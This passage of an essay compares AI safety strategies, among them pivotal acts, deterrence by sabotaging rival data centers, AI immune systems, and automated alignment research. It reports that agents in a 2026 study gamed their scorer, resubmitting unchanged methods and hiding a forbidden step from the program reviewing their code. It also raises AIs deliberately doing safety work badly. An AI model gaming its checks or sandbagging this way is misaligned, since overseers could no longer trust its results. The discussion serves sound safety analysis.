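Dai also doubts that a small team working fast and in secret could ever know that its AI was safe. Cryptographers have published security proofs that anyone could check, and others have found years later that the proofs rested on a false assumption. AI safety is a harder problem, and a secret project has fewer people checking it, so only a reckless team would launch its AI. One commenter on the essay replied that the plan was always supposed to be terrible but better than the alternatives, so listing its faults doesn't show that it should be rejected unless it is also compared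 with another plan.

Even an act that permanently stopped all rivals might not give the world much time. Suppose an AI shuts down every unauthorized project and leaves a global electorate to decide what a later Sovereign should aim for. The world might still have to choose quickly, because the voters are impatient for cures or the operators fear losing control of the AI. In one version of this scenario, all the candidate aims are good except one, which combines everyone's wishes using a formula with an unnoticed flaw. If that aim wins, people live happily for centuries, but few choose to live much longer, and humanity dies out over a few dozen generations.

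Launching the first AI could still count as pivotal, because it would have saved everyone from a much more likely and quicker death. Arbital's definition requires a large improvement in the odds and doesn't mention time. But anyone who recommends an act because it gives people more time has to explain what would keep the operators and the public from rushing.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A lab planning a pivotal act would also have to finish its AI before another country wrecked it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes this point about a proposed American crash program to build superintelligence and gain a monopoly on power. Satellites could easily spot the site, and China would have good reason to attack first because it would be in danger whether the Americans kept control of their AI or lost it.

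"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already exists. A country would begin by spying on a rival's developers. It could then get insiders to tamper with the training data, or have hackers quietly spoil the training so that the finished AI performs poorly. If that failed, it could attack a data center's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the data center itself. Burying the data center would offer some protection, but construction could take three to five times as long and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars.

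Deterrence does fairly well on the first part of the test, since countries can sabotage a data center without aligning an AGI. The main danger is that sabotage could lead to war. To reduce that risk, Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to make clear in advance how they would respond to a threatening project, build data centers far from cities, and open them to inspection. AI inspectors might one day examine a site and report only whether it was following the rules, which would protect its secrets.

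The path to victory is less clear. Hendrycks and colleagues don't want the standoff to last for decades. They hope that countries will grow rich from AI, get on better and jointly supervise a process in which AIs design better AIs, ending in superintelligence. This gives deterrence a next step, which the theorem machine lacked. But Hendrycks and colleagues also say that people would very probably lose control if they ran that process at full speed. They propose to run it slowly, adjusting it constantly and tolerating little risk, but they offer no method for keeping the resulting superintelligence aligned.

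The standoff may also end before relations improve. As developers come to need fewer chips, spies will find their projects harder to spot. Countries also have to decide which projects are threatening enough to attack, and a rival that advances gradually may never do anything that seems to justify a strike.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities it would ban, nobody could verify compliance, and nobody would enforce it. This objection has less force against MIRI's draft treaty, which provides for inspections and, as a last resort, attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues' own proposals for steadying the standoff include verification and joint off-switches, which together would make it a lot like MIRI's treaty.

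### Who supports a pivotal act now

After *AGI Ruin* came out, MIRI staff were still advising the leading developers to aim for whichever act would end the immediate danger and be easiest to align an AI to perform. The institute's work has since moved towards governments. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* expected policy and communications to take priority over research, and listed making an international agreement more likely among the institute's aims. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that if the US starts a national AGI project, it should turn the project towards a long-term moratorium. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky, and argued on the Future of Life Institute's podcast for an international ban on research towards superintelligence.

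One participant in the discussion of Dai's essay described MIRI's campaign for a ban as work on a pivotal act, perhaps to be followed by a program to make people smarter. Arbital's definition allows this, because it doesn't require an AI to perform the act. Someone who says MIRI favors pivotal acts could therefore mean either a treaty or a lab that attacks its rivals.

Critch wrote in 2022 that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to endorse using AGI to shut down everyone else. Altman and Amodei want democracies to get AGI before authoritarian states, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), but winning that race would be a pivotal act only if the winner then prevented the losers from finishing or used its lead in some other way that greatly improved the odds of a good outcome. In 2026 Anthropic said that the world should be able to slow or pause work on the most advanced AI,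 as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports.

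## Judging whether the options are complete

People who use the two-part test to reject a strategy often add that only a few strategies can pass it. Arbital claims only that a strategy has to change the whole situation and that certain strategies could do so. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky comes close to claiming that no others could when he writes of weak pivotal acts that "nothing like that exists". But he is discussing only what people could do with a harmless AI, and he doesn't rule out a treaty or a combination of many smaller measures.

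The later summary with three options (a Sovereign, a Task AGI and global coordination) is complete only if "global coordination" is read broadly. Reading it as an enforced global halt leaves out augmented humans, one of Arbital's own three examples. But if it means any joint effort, it also covers shared security standards, published safety research and better vaccine factories. Nearly every strategy is then on the list, so the list no longer gives a reason to reject any of them. It is more useful to ask where each proposed addition would lead.

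### A change made by many institutions

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) agrees with Yudkowsky that the world needs a very large change, but he wants many institutions to bring it about in separate steps, which he calls a pivotal process. His example is an "AI immune system", in which computers everywhere, including satellites and household devices, become much harder to hack, and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI.

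This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if some companies designed the emitters and various governments installed them. Critch thinks the process is safer because the world changes a piece at a time, and easier because nobody has to fear that one lab is about to transform everything. He doesn't predict that it will succeed, and he asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that the finished system would be enough.

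Yudkowsky replied that the plan sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such plans are.

Other commenters added details that made the plan no less drastic. One thought a non-nuclear emitter would need an explosive charge, so a false alarm might mean firing a missile, possibly into Russia or China. He also thought engineers could already build simple computers that are practically impossible to hack, with unchangeable code and three machines that check each other. Another commenter answered that a system for recognizing rogue AIs could not be that simple, because it would have to take in a lot of information and accept software updates, and a clever AI could use either to hack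 it.

Splitting the work among many institutions therefore doesn't make the result less drastic. A government that installs emitters on its own territory has at least consented to the result, unlike a lab's victims. But the system needs nearly every country's consent, so it faces the same political obstacle as MIRI's treaty.

### Competing AIs and ordinary precautions

In 2019 Wei Dai collected five success stories he had heard from AI safety researchers. Two are roughly the Sovereign and the Task AGI under other names. Another, the "Corrigible Contender", is the clearest example of a route missing from the three-option summary. In it, people have AIs that follow their users' wishes and compete successfully with all other AIs, including any unaligned ones, so nobody needs a lead or has to stop anyone else.

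The drawback is that these AIs can't give up any ability for the sake of safety, because an AI that takes time to check with its user may lose to one that doesn't. Dai's other four stories leave at least some room for that tradeoff. Competing well is also little help if a rival AI can kill everyone.

Dai's "Interim Quality-of-Life Improver" is a limited AI that cures diseases and solves other pressing problems while the great powers hold back anything more capable. It would make a halt more pleasant, but preventing more capable AI would still depend on the halt. In his last story, a leading project uses AI research assistants to extend its lead or speed up its safety work, then moves on to one of the other routes.

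Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, doubts that the world needs anything so definite. He puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the AI safety field stops growing and discovers nothing surprising. The first AIs about as capable as people may be easy to align with precautions such as using one AI to look for faults in another. Safe AIs would then greatly outnumber unsafe ones, and could do alignment research, produce evidence of danger that persuades governments to act, or fix so many security holes that even a very capable AI could not escape.

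Karnofsky, who discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, prefers a "playbook" to a plan. It contains alignment research, safety standards with monitoring, a careful company among the leaders, and protection against the theft of AI models. He says each of these helps somewhat even if people neglect the others, just as a mosquito net with holes still gives some protection against malaria.

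He names three ways he could be wrong. AI might go from human level to far beyond it too fast for anyone to use human-level AI. Human-level AIs might already have dangerous ambitions. Or a few misaligned AIs might be able to destroy more than many aligned ones can protect. He thinks each is less than 50% likely, but together they could still be a serious problem. If each had a 40% chance and they were independent, the chance of avoiding all three would be about 22%.

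### Using AI to make AI safe

Dai's idea of a research assistant has since become a strategy in its own right. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a race between two feedback loops. In one, AIs help build more capable AIs, which help build still more capable ones. In the other, people can use the AIs they already trust to make the next ones safe, measure how dangerous they are, and help restrain development when necessary. The second loop has to stay ahead of the first or slow it down.

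Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a period when AIs can help enormously with safety but could not overpower humanity if they tried. A pause at that point might achieve more than an earlier one because people could use the AIs' help during it. He concedes that the period may be very short or never come. He also says that people have good reason to distrust anyone who races toward dangerous AI and promises to stop at the last second.

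Carlsmith thinks that looking for a single pivotal act can mislead people, because the improvement might come from a huge number of separate actions, a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". However, he still asks for something like Arbital's path to victory. His *Paths and waystations in AI safety* lists intermediate goals such as a global pause, automated alignment researchers and uploaded human brains. He says that anyone who reaches one of these still has to work out how to get from there to the end, and that with a good intermediate goal, it is clear why the rest becomes much easier.

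Scher and colleagues accept that automating alignment research might work if companies had a detailed plan and were much more careful than they are now, but they still call it an irresponsible gamble. AIs that are safe enough to use may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones may be too dangerous to use. This is Yudkowsky's argument against weak pivotal acts, applied to research. Carlsmith takes the same worry seriously and adds that AIs might deliberately do safety work badly while doing other work well, and that people might be unable to tell good safety research from bad.

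### What automated researchers can do so far

By 2026 researchers could test part of this. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten known faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and shared the results.

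A separate program scored the trained models on three to five tests per fault. The agents knew which tests these were but never saw the questions. The score was a geometric mean, so a method got zero if even one test showed no improvement. The program also rejected any method that made a model clearly worse at general tasks.

For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model's result on a test the agents did not know about. Chen and colleagues then tried selected methods on models up to 4.7 times as large, and the improvement persisted.

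They also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. But agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own, and an agent cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a person.

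Monitors caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and others hid a forbidden step from the program that reviewed their code. Chen and colleagues excluded these runs. They had chosen the task for its clear rules and score, which also helped them recognize cheating.

The results of much alignment research can't be scored. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor other AIs notice, even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. Developers would then build the next system believing it was safe. That is worse than finding no solution, because developers who know they have failed can still choose not to build the system.

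*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI can judge research without such a score. It showed models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and checked whether they preferred the same proposal as experienced researchers. The researchers had discussed their disagreements, and the test used only judgments they felt strongly confident about. Human agreement on these pairs was an estimated 77%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 60%, where guessing would get 50%. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the model may have done barely better than guessing.

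Agreeing with experts isn't the same as being right, and the experts didn't often agree with each other. Still, the findings suggest that AI can already speed up work on faults people know how to measure, while people still have to decide which other research is worth doing and whether to believe the results. If AIs learn to improve capabilities before they learn to make these judgments, safety work will fall behind. The research-assistant route has an obvious next step, but nobody has shown that it leads all the way to an aligned superintelligence.

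### Defensive technology

People could also try to make the world harder to harm. Carlsmith suggests using AI to secure software, watch for rogue AIs, block manipulation, detect new diseases sooner, and produce vaccines faster. This resembles "d/acc", a 2023 proposal by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, to develop defensive technologies ahead of harmful ones.

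Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks will be cheap to carry out and impossibly hard to defend against, perhaps including biological weapons. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have the advantage at first. For example, AI might eventually secure all critical computer systems, but other AIs will probably be able to break into them before then. A superintelligence might also invent new kinds of weapons that nobody has prepared for, and a single one would be enough to defeat the defenders.

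This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to build superintelligence and rely on defenses to survive it, but a weaker one to Carlsmith, who mainly wants defenses to contain less capable AIs while people use those AIs for safety research. With a superintelligence, he expects that people will also have to control its motivations.

### Whether small steps add up

One critic on LessWrong called the idea of a pivotal act a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder. The critic argued that engineers make a nuclear power plant safe with many layers of protection, not one heroic intervention, and challenged readers to name a pivotal act from the last three billion years. A defender of the term answered that AGI is a new kind of event, so the history of other complex systems is a poor guide to it. He added that people who avoid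 concrete plans tend to feel more hopeful than they should.

Simple arithmetic can support either of them. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 10%, so the odds are 1 to 9, and ten independent measures would each multiply those odds by 1.5. The first alone would raise the chance to only 14%. All ten would multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, raising the chance to about 86%. By Arbital's standard, the ten measures are pivotal together but not individually.

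The result depends heavily on the starting probability. If the chance of a good outcome is 0.1%, the same ten measures raise it only to about 5%. Yudkowsky and Karnofsky could therefore agree about how much each measure helps and still disagree about whether to look for something more drastic.

If six developers can each build an AI that would kill everyone, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all six hold back is 0.9⁶, or 53%. If five of them were certain to hold back, the chance would rise only to 90%, and if the sixth were certain to go ahead, everyone would die however careful the other five were. Yudkowsky describes this situation, with one leading developer and five others that catch up with it.

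The multiplying odds fit measures that help everyone at once, such as a cheap alignment method that all developers adopt or better evidence about which models are dangerous. The six-developer model better fits voluntary restraint or one company's safety rules. Defenses can change which model applies. If they let the world survive one reckless developer but not two, the chance of survival in the example would rise from 53% to 89%. Much of the dispute about small steps is therefore about whether a single misaligned AI could kill everyone.

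### Futures between perfect and worthless

Arbital's argument also assumes that the long-run future will be either very valuable or close to worthless. If there are many possibilities in between, a strategy could be worth choosing because it makes the future somewhat better, even if it opens no path to victory. Carlsmith allows for one such possibility, "costly non-failure," in which people avoid losing control to AI but give up some of the main benefits of superintelligence. A permanent halt could end this way, an outcome he considers much better than extinction.

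*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, argues against the all-or-nothing premise. It mainly criticizes Bostrom's rule that people who want to do the most good should maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. The rule makes sense if nearly all likely futures fall into two narrow groups, one with almost no value and one with very high value. The paper calls this claim about futures Dichotomy and considers three defenses of it.

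One defense is that any reasonably good civilization will eventually become nearly perfect. Forethought replies that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or take steps never to find out. Another defense is that value has an upper limit, which any flourishing civilization would come close to. But suffering does not seem to have a similar limit, so bad futures could still differ enormously.

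The last defense of Dichotomy is that the best use of matter and energy is so much better than any other that all other uses have almost no value by comparison. Forethought is undecided about this but doesn't think Dichotomy would follow even if it were true, because different groups may divide up space. If people who use resources in the best way control 30% of them, the future has about 30% of its possible value.

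This point is a problem for Arbital's position. If advanced minds keep their goals, as Yudkowsky argues, then a universe divided among groups with different goals would stay divided. Forethought relies on a similar idea when it argues that AGI could enforce a constitution forever by keeping exact copies of itself and checking that they haven't changed.

To compare strategies without the premise, let *P* be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future if people do avoid it. Changing from the status quo *b* to an action *x* then changes the expected value by

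(*P*ₓ − *P*_b)*K*_b + *P*ₓ(*K*ₓ − *K*_b).

The first part is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the change in how good the future is if we avoid one. Forethought's example is a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make the future 5% worse by locking in authoritarian control. With *K*_b set to 1, the result is 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04, so the world government does more harm than good, even though Bostrom's rule would recommend it.

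The same calculation applies to a pivotal act or a treaty that concentrates power. Suppose it would make the surviving future 20% worse. For someone who thinks it would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 10% to 50%, the result is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.3, a large gain. For someone who thinks it would raise the chance from 95% to 99%, the result is 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.95 ≈ −0.16, a loss. Giving up the all-or-nothing premise would therefore do little to change Yudkowsky's mind about drastic measures, but people who are more optimistic about AI would have a strong reason to refuse them.
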